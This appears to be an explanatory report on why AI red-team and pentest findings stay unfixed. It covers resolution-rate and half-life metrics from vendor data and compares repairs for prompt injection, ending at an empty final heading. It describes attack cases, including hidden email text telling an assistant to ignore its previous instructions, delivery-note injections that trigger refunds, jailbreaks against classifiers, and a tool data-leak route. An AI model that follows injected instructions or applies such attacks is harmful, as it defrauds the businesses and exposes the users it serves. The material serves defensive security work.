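# Why AI red-team findings go unfixed, and how their repair is funded and scheduled

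## What an AI red-team finding is and how it can be closed

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an adversary or a careless user might. NIST, the US standards agency, describes *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which the enemy's pieces were red. American Cold War simulations later used red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. AI developers adopted the practice late, and few people in the field knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

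Many people now use "red teaming" for almost any test of an AI system. But *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that red teaming is a single phase in a broader testing process.

A penetration test, or pentest, is older and narrower than AI red-teaming. It is a time-limited, contracted attempt to break into a system, and it ends in a written list of flaws. The definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* describe assessors trying to defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. An AI red team may also test what the product does to a user who means no harm. The two overlap in practice because security firms now sell pentests of AI products. Much of the available data on repair comes from those firms.

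Some large companies have internal red teams. Microsoft's was formed in 2018 and had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). Other companies hire contractors. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models from the big laboratories, and independent researchers find flaws without being hired to look for them. The tester's position affects repair because an internal team knows which colleagues run the product, while an outside researcher must first find out whom to contact.

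### What a finding contains

A finding records one flaw, with evidence, a severity rating and usually a suggested repair. This format comes from pentesting, and IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes pentest reports similarly. Microsoft's team breaks an AI finding into the system under test, the actor the testers imitate (such as a scammer or an ordinary user), the steps of the attack, the weakness that allows it, and the impact. Automated tools record more. The platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) stores the exact prompt and response, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied, and a link to the whole conversation.

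An AI finding can be less certain than all that detail suggests. A conventional security flaw is usually reproducible and explainable, and its severity is fairly easy to judge. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that when a prompt draws a harmful answer from a model, testers may not know how likely the prompt is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same, and people can disagree about whether the answer was harmful. Testers can at least estimate how likely the prompt is to work again by repeating the attack and measuring the share of attempts that succeed, called the attack success rate.

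The number of findings can also depend on how testers count them. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating an AI weakness with no known fix as a class, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. A tester who follows that advice might report six findings where another reports one.

A finding also differs from an incident. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reserves "incident" for a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, and uses "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that would allow such a violation, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Most red-team findings are flaws that are not known to have hurt anyone.

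### Three kinds of flaw

Some findings concern ordinary software inside an AI product. Microsoft's testers examined a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could upload a malicious video file to make the service send requests to internal systems that outsiders should never reach. The flaw did not depend on the AI model. Flaws in widely used components often have a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which lets others track the flaw and its repair.

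Other findings concern how a company has connected the model to data and tools. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. A scammer sends an email with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show the user a malicious link. This attack is called prompt injection. Someone places text where an AI system will read it, and the system follows it as if its user or operator had written it. The damage depends on which data and tools the assistant can access.

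A finding can also concern the model's own behaviour. Microsoft's testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress, including one who expressed an intent to harm themselves, to see whether its replies might make matters worse. The testers described the weakness as improper safety training. This kind of finding doesn't require an attacker or a broken component.

A finding can involve both the model and the system around it. Prompt injection works because language models struggle to tell instructions from data, but it becomes harmful when someone gives the model access to, for example, a mailbox. A company that cannot change the model may still be able to change what it can access, so how a finding is classified affects who can act on it.

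Cobalt, which sells pentests by subscription, breaks down its AI findings by type in *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026). Prompt injection made up 37.6% of them. Insecure output handling, where other software uses the model's output without checking it, made up 10.2%, and excessive agency, where the model has more power to act than it needs, made up 4%. Together with the other types listed, these account for a little under 60% of the findings. The rest presumably includes many ordinary software flaws, since Cobalt stresses that AI products have all the weaknesses of conventional software as well as new ones.

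### The support assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company puts a customer-support assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a model rented from an AI laboratory, reads help articles and order records, and can issue refunds. The company hires a testing firm once, and the testers deliver 40 findings, 13 of them high-risk. Some months later, the company has fixed 5 of the 13, and 8 are still open.

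In Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026*, 32% of findings from AI pentests were high-risk, and customers had resolved 38% of those. At these rates, 40 findings would include about 13 high-risk ones, of which customers would have resolved about five. Cyentia, a research firm, analysed more than 16,500 pentests by Cobalt at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years, but only some of these were AI pentests. Cobalt supplied the data and sells the tests, so it gains when AI products look risky.

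The same example illustrates three measures of repair. The resolution rate is the share of findings the company has closed so far, which for the high-risk ones is 5 of 13, or 38%. The backlog is all findings open at a given moment, here the 8 high-risk ones plus any still open among the 27 less serious ones. The half-life is the number of days it takes to close half of all findings, with those still open included in the total. The high-risk findings will have no half-life until the company closes a seventh, however quickly it closed the first five.

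### From discovery to an owner

In one of the 13, a tester places an order and types a sentence into the delivery-note field telling the assistant to refund the order in full. The tester then asks the assistant where the parcel is. The assistant reads the order record, including the note, and issues the refund in 6 of 20 attempts, an attack success rate of 30%.

Testers found this flaw only because someone had asked them to look for that kind of problem. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports an experiment with automated attackers in which the risk domain named in the instructions shifted the results about as much as the choice of target model did. The paper concludes that a test cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were not told to look for. If the company had asked only about offensive language, the testers would not have found the refund flaw.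 Time also limits discovery, since red teaming inside companies competes with the release schedule for attention, as *PersonaTeaming* (2026) notes.

The next step is to report the finding. A contracted tester enters it in a platform that the customer can see. Outside researchers have a harder time. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Most forms collected the model's name but no standard details of its version or how the reporter had accessed it, which developers say they need to repair a flaw. Many researchers did not know that some of the channels existed. A report can stall at this stage because it goes to the wrong organisation or contains too little information for anyone to reproduce the flaw.

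Someone then has to check the finding and rate it. Under the scheme in Cobalt's *Severity Levels*, testers multiply likelihood by impact. A score of 25 is critical, 16 to 24 is high, 5 to 15 is medium, and anything lower is minor. Suppose the testers give the refund flaw 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, for a score of 16, which is just enough to rate as high. If the company's engineers argue that an attack which fails 70% of the time deserves a 3 for likelihood, the score falls to 12, which is medium, and the finding is no longer among the 13. Such arguments can take weeks. The rating also depends on the method. Cobalt gives each finding a CVSS score as well, a standard measure of technical severity that initially leaves out the business context, and it warns that the two ratings can differ. The automated platform in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* bases severity on the type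 of harm and the degree to which the model complied.

After the rating, the finding needs an owner, a person or team who must act on it. The testers are rarely that owner. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have the resources to address them. At least three groups could own the refund flaw: the support department that runs the assistant, the engineers who wrote the refund tool, and the laboratory that supplies the model. Each has a plausible reason to think the problem belongs to one of the others.

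An owner usually also gets a remediation deadline, or SLA (service-level agreement), which is the number of days allowed for closing a finding of a given severity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends settling accountability, severity-based timelines and retesting in the red team's specification before the attack begins, but notes that enforcement will depend on company policy or regulation. Current guidance is often vaguer. Sinha and colleagues list the duties that testers and their hosts owe each other in a table that covers scope, legal protection and disclosure. They mention repair only in the surrounding text, where they describe the host developing and implementing it with the red team, and they give no deadline.

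### Four decisions, and the absence of one

The owner can remediate the flaw by removing its cause, or mitigate it by making it harder to exploit or less damaging while the cause remains. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named person to leave the finding open. The owner can also decline the finding on the ground that it describes no flaw. It is easy to do none of these. The table applies each outcome to the refund finding and gives the label it would probably get in the system that Cobalt's *Finding States* describes.

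| Outcome | The refund finding | Is the flaw still there? | Cobalt's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remediate | The company takes the refund tool away from the assistant; only staff issue refunds | No | Fixed |
| Mitigate | The assistant can refund small sums only | Yes, at lower cost | Fixed or Accepted Risk |
| Accept | The head of support signs a note that the losses are tolerable | Yes | Accepted Risk |
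| Decline | The company shows that the payment system would have blocked every one of the refunds | No, if the company is right | Declined |
| Nobody decides | The finding waits | Yes | Pending Fix |

One finding can call for more than one of these. In the video-processing case, the developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the cause, and also moved it into an isolated environment, which limits the damage if a similar flaw turns up later. For prompt injection, the usual choice is mitigation, because nobody has a dependable way to remove the cause. Even the remediation in the table is narrow. It stops the assistant from giving money away, but the assistant may still follow instructions in a delivery note, and the next tool the company connects could bring the problem back.

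An organisation can accept a risk without being negligent. Majumdar and colleagues say that organisations need not address every risk a red team identifies, though they call red teaming "performative" where nobody tracks, prioritises, repairs and verifies the findings. Accepting a risk differs from neglecting it because the decision is recorded. In *Remediate Findings*, Cobalt asks customers to give a reason for accepting a risk, and its platform shows who accepted it.

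However, a single label can cover different decisions. Cobalt's "Accepted Risk" covers customers who do nothing about a minor flaw and those who plan to control it by non-technical means. "Fixed" means that a tester could no longer reproduce the problem, which may be because the flaw was repaired or because a filter catches only the tester's wording. A resolution rate doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

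Who can decline a finding also varies. On Cobalt's platform, the customer may dispute a finding, but the testers decide whether it is valid. When an outside researcher reports a flaw to an AI developer, the developer usually decides whether it is valid, and would also have to pay for the repair.

### Repair, retest and closure

If the owner of the refund finding chooses a repair, engineers have to build it. The repair can stall because they have other work or because it requires changing a model that the company does not control.

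Cobalt retests a repair only when the customer asks. Its testers repeat the attack within seven days of the request and mark the finding "Fixed" if they cannot reproduce it; otherwise it goes back to "Pending Fix". Free retesting ends after 6 or 12 months, depending on the subscription, or sooner if the contract runs out, so a slow repair may be finished too late for a free retest. A retest can also miss an AI flaw that remains, since a single attempt at the refund attack would fail 70% of the time even if the company had changed nothing.

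According to Cobalt's *Pentest States*, a pentest stays in a phase named "Remediation" until the customer has either fixed or accepted every finding, and then it closes. A closed pentest may therefore include accepted findings whose flaws are still in the product. A pentest can also stay in "Remediation" for a year while nobody fixes anything. In that case, no one has refused the repair or formally accepted the risk, and the status suggests that work is under way.

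Another test can disturb this arrangement. Cobalt's *Findings* explains that Cobalt's testers check whether each earlier finding that is open or accepted can still be reproduced. The company in the example, however, tested its assistant only once.

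## How many findings stay open

Cobalt's records, which supplied the rates for the support-assistant example, are the main source of numbers on how many AI findings stay open. According to Cobalt's press release *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company exports its pentest records, removes details that would identify clients, and gives the records to Cyentia for analysis.

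Cobalt began testing AI products in 2022, so its data covers only a few years. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* reports that nearly a third of AI findings were serious and that Cobalt's customers had resolved about a fifth of those. The 2026 edition reports the same share of serious findings and a higher repair rate, though it was still the lowest for any type of test.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
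|---|---|---|
| Pentests of all kinds | over 16,000 | over 16,500 |
| Organisations | over 2,700 | nearly 3,000 |
| Period | ten years | five years |
| High-risk share of AI findings | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk share of all findings | 13% | 12% |
| High-risk AI findings resolved | 21% | 38% |
| High-risk findings resolved, all tests | 69% | 86% in the typical organisation |
| Findings of any severity resolved | 48% | 52% |

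The 69% is a share of all serious findings across all organisations, while the 86% describes the typical organisation. Suppose nine companies have 10 high-risk findings each and each fix nine, while a tenth has 110 and fixes 19. The typical company has fixed 90%, yet half of the 200 findings are still open. The AI rate of 38% is a share of findings, so 69% is the fairer comparison, even though it is a year older. Cobalt's press release adds to the confusion by putting 86% and 52% in one sentence, as if both described high-risk findings.

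### Cobalt's reasons for the low rate

Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* offers several explanations. Few companies employ people who understand both security and AI. Some flaws sit in a model that another company supplies, and the supplier may not hurry to fix them. Companies often bring in the security team late and press it to approve the release. Budgets and regulation lag behind adoption. Some customers decide that a flaw is unlikely to cause a breach or a fine, and ship the product.

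In Cobalt's 2026 press release, its chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, says the poor fix rate is "largely attributable to issues within LLM models themselves", which customers often cannot fix directly.

That is probably part of the answer, but Cobalt's breakdown of its 2024 findings suggests it isn't most of it. The most common finding in AI tests that year, at 19.4%, was SQL injection, an old web flaw in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. Stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, made up 9.7%, and prompt injection made up 11.5%. A company can fix SQL injection and cross-site scripting in its own code without help from an AI laboratory. The breakdown covers findings of every severity, so it doesn't show how many of the unrepaired serious ones were flaws a company could fix itself, though SQL injection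 is rarely minor.

The 2026 findings of another testing firm, CyberCX of Australia, were similar. A summary on the website Shadow AI Watch describes applications that relied on the model to decide who a user was and what that user could see. Testers could change those decisions with the right prompts. Ordinary application code should make these decisions instead, and the company that built the application can make that change.

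Ollmann's explanation may fit the newer findings better. Prompt injection's share had more than tripled in Cobalt's 2026 breakdown, and companies can usually only mitigate that kind of flaw.

### Why repairs rose and also slowed

The resolution rate rose from 21% to 38%, but the time customers took to close a serious AI finding nearly doubled, from 19 days to 36, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* and Salivio's (2026) *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws*. Both call this a mean, as Cobalt did when it published the 19-day figure, but Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* calls it a median.

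Companies can appear to improve while getting slower because the mean time to resolve (MTTR) is the average number of days to repair only the findings that have been fixed. If a company fixes four of 10 findings, after 5, 7, 9 and 11 days, its MTTR is 8 days, which looks excellent even though six findings are still open. The findings have no half-life yet because fewer than half have been fixed.

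Now suppose the engineers keep working on a difficult fifth finding and close it on day 120. The mean rises to about 30 days, making the company look almost four times slower when all it has done is fix one more flaw. The half-life, previously undefined, is now 120 days. Ollmann prefers half-life for this reason in Cobalt's *5 Key Takeaways from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026), and points out that mean time to resolve covers only the findings a company has fixed.

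The same arithmetic applies to Cobalt's figures. Of every 100 serious AI findings, customers closed 21 in the first year, in 19 days on average, and 38 in the second, in 36 days on average. If 21 of those 38 again averaged 19 days, the other 17 must have averaged 57. Cobalt's interpretation is that customers made the easy repairs first and have since moved on to harder ones.

Differences in the age of the findings would produce the same pattern. In a young set of findings, only the quick repairs have had time to happen. As the set ages, it includes slower repairs too, so the share closed and the average repair time both rise even if engineers work no differently. Suppose customers close half of the remaining open findings every 100 days. They will have closed 29% of the findings reported 50 days ago and 88% of those reported 300 days ago. Cobalt's AI tests go back only to 2022, while the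 2025 edition compared them with tests spanning a decade. Age could explain some of the gap between 21% and 69%, and some of the later improvement.

AI differs from other software mostly in how many findings customers never close. For the flaws that companies do fix, Cobalt's figures don't support Help Net Security's claim that they fix AI flaws "slower than anything else". The 19 days in the 2025 edition was the shortest time for any type of test. Even 36 days is close to the 39 days that the median organisation takes to fix high-risk findings of all kinds, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026).

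Conventional software has had a milder version of this problem for years. Cyentia found that the median time to resolve a serious finding fell from 112 days in 2017 to 37 in 2024, while the share that customers resolved at all barely changed.

### The best and worst programmes

Cyentia ranked organisations by the half-life of their high-risk findings, meaning the time they took to fix half of them. The half-life was 10 days in the best tenth of organisations and 249 days in the worst tenth. Both groups started with about the same share of high-risk findings, so the difference arose after the testers delivered their reports.

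If an organisation closes findings at a constant rate, the share still open after a given number of days is one half raised to the power of (days ÷ half-life). Ninety days is nine half-lives for the best programmes, so about 0.2% of their findings are still open. For the worst programmes, 90 days is just over a third of a half-life, so about 78% are still open. If a company in the best group started with 13 high-risk findings, it would probably have none open after 90 days. A company in the worst group would have about 10 open after 90 days and four or five after a year.

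The constant rate is a simplification that probably makes the best programmes look better than they are. Engineers tend to fix the easy flaws first, so the last few findings take much longer than the formula predicts. The half-lives also cover high-risk findings from every kind of test, and an organisation might close ordinary web flaws in 10 days but leave its AI findings unfixed for a year.

A half-life is also easily mistaken for an average. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) describes findings that "sit open for an average of 249 days", and Help Net Security repeats this. At a constant closing rate, a half-life of 249 days means an average of about 359 days, because some findings stay open for a very long time.

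### Counts from other firms

CyberCX (2026) provides a partial check on Cobalt's figures. The firm, part of Accenture, drew on more than 70,000 findings from over 7,500 engagements for more than 1,400 customers in three years. Half of its pentests of AI applications turned up at least one severe finding. Shadow AI Watch gives the rate for ordinary web applications as 26%.

CyberCX's 50% is the share of tests that found at least one severe flaw, while Cobalt's 32% is the share of findings that were serious. A test with 20 findings, one of them severe, would add a full test to CyberCX's count but only one serious finding in 20 to Cobalt's. The two percentages therefore can't be compared directly, but both firms find serious flaws about twice as often, or somewhat more, in AI products as in their usual work.

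CyberCX says much less about repair. In its *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* (2026), Liam O'Shannessy, a director of its testing practice, answers a question about whether organisations are getting better at acting on critical findings and fixing them faster. He says they are but gives no figures. So CyberCX supports the claim that AI products have more serious flaws but can't confirm that so many of them stay open.

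Orca Security, which sells software that scans companies' cloud systems, examined more than 1,200 organisations in the second quarter of 2026 for its *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026). It counted 104,390 alerts about AI packages for which a fix was available, of which 104,284 (99.9%) were open.

An alert is much weaker evidence of a problem than a red-team finding. The scanner raises one when a company has installed a version of a package, which is ready-made software that developers build into their own, with a known flaw, usually one with a CVE. Nobody has tried an attack or shown that the product uses the faulty part of the package. In the support assistant, an old image library would trigger an alert even if the assistant never opened an image. The refund flaw would not trigger one, because no public catalogue lists what a company's own assistant does with a delivery note.

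Orca's idea of an AI package is also wide. It includes numpy, which handles numerical work of every kind, and Pillow, which processes images.

The way alerts disappear may also push the figure up. Once a company updates a package, a scan of its installed software no longer finds the flawed version, so a count made from such scans would consist almost entirely of open alerts. Whether this happened depends on how long Orca keeps closed alerts in its total. A rate of 0.1% is so low that something like this seems more likely than 1,200 organisations installing almost no updates.

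Orca's figures on individual flaws are more persuasive. Of the organisations using AI, 46.9% still had a numpy version with a medium-severity flaw that became public in 2021. The repair takes little more than an update and some testing, and no help from a model supplier. Cloud Security Alliance's *Over 80% of Organizations That Miss 24-Hour Patch Window Report Security Incidents* (2026) indicates that neglect like this has consequences.

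Two other sources give repair times for software in general, and they point in opposite directions. According to Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), Verizon's annual study of data breaches found that the median time to patch a vulnerability rose from 32 days to 43. Synack, another seller of pentests, reports the reverse. Its average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours*. (The article also calls the drop "approximately 47%", but 63 to 38 is a fall of 40%.)

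The two sources don't necessarily conflict. Patching usually means installing a repair that a supplier has already published, while a company often has to write its own repair for a pentest finding. Synack's customers also pay for regular testing and may be more attentive than most. Neither source separates AI products from the rest, so they are mainly useful for comparison. Companies commonly take five or six weeks to repair ordinary software, and the 36 days for AI findings falls in that range.

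### How far to trust these figures

Cobalt's resolution rate may miss some repairs, because a finding stays open on its platform if the customer fixes the problem but never requests a retest. Nobody knows how common this is. If customers had fixed a quarter of the high-risk AI findings listed as open, the true rate would be about 54% instead of 38%.

The opposite error is just as easy to imagine. An attack on an unrepaired flaw can fail in a single retest, as the refund attack usually would, and the flaw then counts as resolved.

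Another weakness is that the AI sample may be small. The 16,000 or so pentests include all kinds of tests, and Cobalt's 2025 report on AI describes its AI tests only as a "specific subset", without giving their number. The smallest total that fits all seven rounded percentages in its breakdown of 2024 findings is 165, including 32 SQL injections and 19 prompt injections. The real total could be larger, but if it was close to 165, only about 53 of that year's AI findings were serious, and repairing one of them would move the year's resolution rate by almost two points. A few diligent customers could then noticeably change the rate, and a figure like the 38.4% that Help Net Security prints would be too precise for the sample.

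All these findings also come from one company's customers. Organisations that pay for pentests presumably care more about security than those that don't, so the overall share of findings left open could be higher. But some buy the test mainly to satisfy an auditor or a client. In Cobalt's 2026 survey, 40% of organisations tested primarily for compliance. Such companies may have little reason to fix the findings, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

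"Serious" does not have a fixed meaning either. Cobalt's 2025 report defines it as high or critical risk, while the 2026 edition speaks of "high-risk" findings. CyberCX calls a finding severe if an attacker who discovered it first could have hacked the organisation. Orca relies on published scores for each CVE, which measure the flaw in the package, not how the product uses it. Even within Cobalt's data, the rating of an AI flaw is open to dispute. If testers overrate AI findings, they could exaggerate both of Cobalt's headline numbers, raising the share of high-risk findings and lowering the resolution rate, because customers will reasonably leave an overrated flaw until later.

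Cobalt also has an interest in how its numbers are received, and this shows in its marketing. The page for the *Pulse* report states that for every serious AI vulnerability a customer fixes, "two more remain open", but a 38% resolution rate leaves 1.6 open for each one fixed. *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), Cobalt's announcement of the previous year's results, reports that organisations resolve 21% of all generative AI flaws, although the figure covers only serious ones. The number of organisations in the 2026 data also varies by source, from "over 1,500 customers" in Ollmann's article to 2,700 in the press release and nearly 3,000 in Cyentia's summary.

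A low repair rate is awkward publicity for a firm that sells pentests, and Cobalt could have chosen not to publish it, so its commercial interest doesn't mean that it invented the gap. That interest shows more in the remedy Cobalt proposes for open findings, which is usually more frequent pentesting.

Of these sources, Cyentia's work comes closest to an independent count, but Cyentia only did the analysis. Cobalt, its partner in the publication, employed the testers who found the flaws, rated them and decided when a repair had passed. CyberCX, Orca and Synack analyse their own customers' data and sell the service that produces it. Surveys are no substitute for these records, since 57% of executives but only 15% of security practitioners say their organisation consistently meets its repair deadlines.

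An academic group or a public body could do better with a fairly simple study. Researchers would follow a fixed set of AI findings from the day of the report, repeat each attack many times after 90 days and again after a year, and publish the number of findings along with the percentages. They would retest whether or not the customer asked, to distinguish the flaws that companies had left unfixed from those they had fixed without telling anyone.

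## How an AI flaw is repaired and how a repair is checked

An ordinary software flaw usually has a repair that removes it. For example, parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending a visitor's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never runs that text as code. Flaws in a model's behaviour rarely have such a repair, and the people responsible for fixing them have to choose among partial ones.

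The table shows six repairs applied to the support assistant's refund flaw, ordered roughly from least to most burdensome for the company. The burden of the last three comes more from lost features than from computing. The times are rough estimates for a small product.

| Repair | In the support assistant | Who can make it | Time | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions | The company tells the model to ignore requests in delivery notes | The company | Hours | Honest notes, such as a request to leave the parcel next door |
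| Filters | A second model reads notes and replies and blocks suspicious ones | The company or the laboratory | Days to months | Harmless messages that look suspicious |
| Further training | The laboratory trains the model to disregard such notes | Whoever holds the model itself | Days to months | Other behaviour, including earlier repairs |
| Fewer permissions | The assistant proposes refunds and staff approve them | The company | Hours to days | Instant refunds |
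| Redesign | Ordinary code decides on refunds and the model only writes the reply | The company | Weeks to months | Flexibility in unusual cases |
| Withdrawal | The company takes the assistant off its website | The company | Minutes, once someone decides | Everything the assistant did |

### Changed instructions

An operator can quickly edit a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before every conversation, and doing so adds almost nothing to running costs. Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, describes a 2026 challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. Irarrázaval's system prompt told the model, Claude Opus 4.6, never to reveal credentials or run commands because of something in an email. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. Willison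 credits much of this to the training that laboratories now give their models, so the instructions may have contributed little. He still advises against relying on such defences where a successful attack would do irreversible damage.

Instructions do seem to have some effect. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores better on safety measures with the system prompt from Anthropic's chat product than as the bare model developers use. A company that rents the bare model therefore starts with weaker safeguards than the chat product has, and Anthropic recommends that it add comparable ones itself.

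Operators can also mark untrusted text, for instance by enclosing each delivery note in labels that identify it as data. Microsoft does this and calls it "spotlighting", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 8 December 2025, NCSC technical director David C accepts that such marking makes attacks harder. But the model still reads the labels and the note as one stream of text, so a differently worded attack may succeed even if the marking stops the tester's.

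### Filters and their price

A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks anything that looks harmful. The crudest kind is a list of forbidden phrases. David C warns against such lists because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

A classifier is a better filter. It is a model, often a small one, trained to sort acceptable text from harmful text. Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of classifiers. It built them to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In particular, it wanted to stop "universal" jailbreaks, where one strategy works on most of the forbidden questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

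Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version. In an automated test with 10,000 attack prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the model protected by the lighter version. That version increased computing by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It used less computing than the prototype partly because its classifiers were based on a smaller model, according to the research paper of the same title (2025).

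In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack the lighter version for a week. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the attack. The prototype had withstood nearly as many hours, so the lighter version may be somewhat less robust. The comparison isn't exact, because an automated grader gave the public quick feedback on each attempt and Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week. In real use, it could have retrained them after the first success.

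The next generation came about a year later. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. The oldest checks questions and answers separately. An exchange classifier checks each answer together with its question, which catches more but uses 50% more compute. The two-stage system runs everything through a lightweight classifier and passes only the tenth flagged as suspicious to a better one. In the production system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity while it writes. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation.

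| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious flaws found | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Production, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The fall in added computation looks reliable. If the older filters added 23.7% more computation, 3.5% of that is a little under 1%, which fits the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

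The same announcement reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but that claim is weaker. The 0.38% represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and Anthropic called the increase statistically insignificant. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older design refused 0.073% of real traffic. By that measure, refusals fell by about a third, and the production system refuses slightly more than the two-stage one did. Even so, one refusal in 2,000 requests would cause few problems for a support desk. A filter for refund fraud would probably refuse legitimate requests more often, because fraudulent and honest complaints resemble each other more than chemistry homework resembles weapons research.

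A good classifier stops many variants of an attack because Anthropic trains it on a wide range of generated examples and can generate more when a new kind of attack appears. Expert testers working outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took considerable effort and automated tools.

Safeguards can also make prompt injection much less likely to succeed, but their effect varies. In Anthropic's own tests of a browser agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. Earlier in the year, VentureBeat reported a smaller effect for an agent that used the older Opus 4.6 to operate a computer's graphical interface. Safeguards reduced the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

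### Further training

A company that rents a model usually cannot retrain it, so the laboratory has to make this repair. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI does this for Atlas, a browser whose agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a second model to attack the agent. The attacker proposes a malicious text, a simulator runs the agent against it, and the attacker uses the agent's reasoning to revise the attack. When the attacker finds a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent on the cases where the agent fails and looks for weaknesses in the monitoring and instructions around the model.

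OpenAI had already released one model retrained this way to every Atlas user when it published the account on 22 December 2025. The account contains no success rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped.

The main danger of training is that it changes the whole model. A model trained to disregard instructions in emails may also disregard a legitimate request that the user forwarded. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, so they favour having attackers and defenders work together continuously rather than relying on a single round of testing. A laboratory therefore has to repeat its older tests after each round of training, which adds to the cost. Training also can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so Sinha and colleagues treat flaws in released open models as beyond repair.

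### Fewer permissions, redesign and withdrawal

The remaining repairs don't require the model to recognise an attack. They limit what happens when it fails to.

David C repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer. Under this rule, a model that is processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, customers cannot issue their own refunds, so an assistant reading a customer's delivery note shouldn't be able to issue one either. An attacker then couldn't trigger a refund through the note, however it was worded.

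Anthropic made a repair of this kind in 2026. Willison reports that a researcher, Ayush Paul, found a way to make Claude's web-reading tool leak a user's name, home city and employer. The tool could already open only addresses from a few permitted sources, but these included links inside pages it had fetched. Anthropic stopped the tool from opening those links. The repair had no running cost, but Claude could no longer follow a trail of links by itself. The case also shows that a fixed rule is reliable only if the people who write it have thought of every route around it.

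When a person has to approve each risky action an AI takes, they can start approving out of habit. A support worker who approves 200 refunds a day, for example, may well approve a fraudulent one too. According to Willison, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session for them to approve. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic calculated that its automated check would have blocked 89% of those commands, though the company had an interest in that result because it was about to make the check the default.

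Redesign goes further by moving the decision out of the model. One example is Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as using "information flow control". Systems of this kind track where each piece of text came from and use ordinary code to stop untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions. For the support assistant, a developer might write code that checks whether the parcel is late and whether the customer has already had a refund. Such code costs little to run. The main expenses are engineering time and the staff time needed to handle unusual cases that the code did not anticipate.

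Withdrawing a feature is the only repair that leaves nothing to attack, but it is also the most expensive if customers value the feature. David C treats withdrawal as a normal option. He writes that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after other measures, it may not be a good use for a language model.

### Why prompt injection has no complete repair

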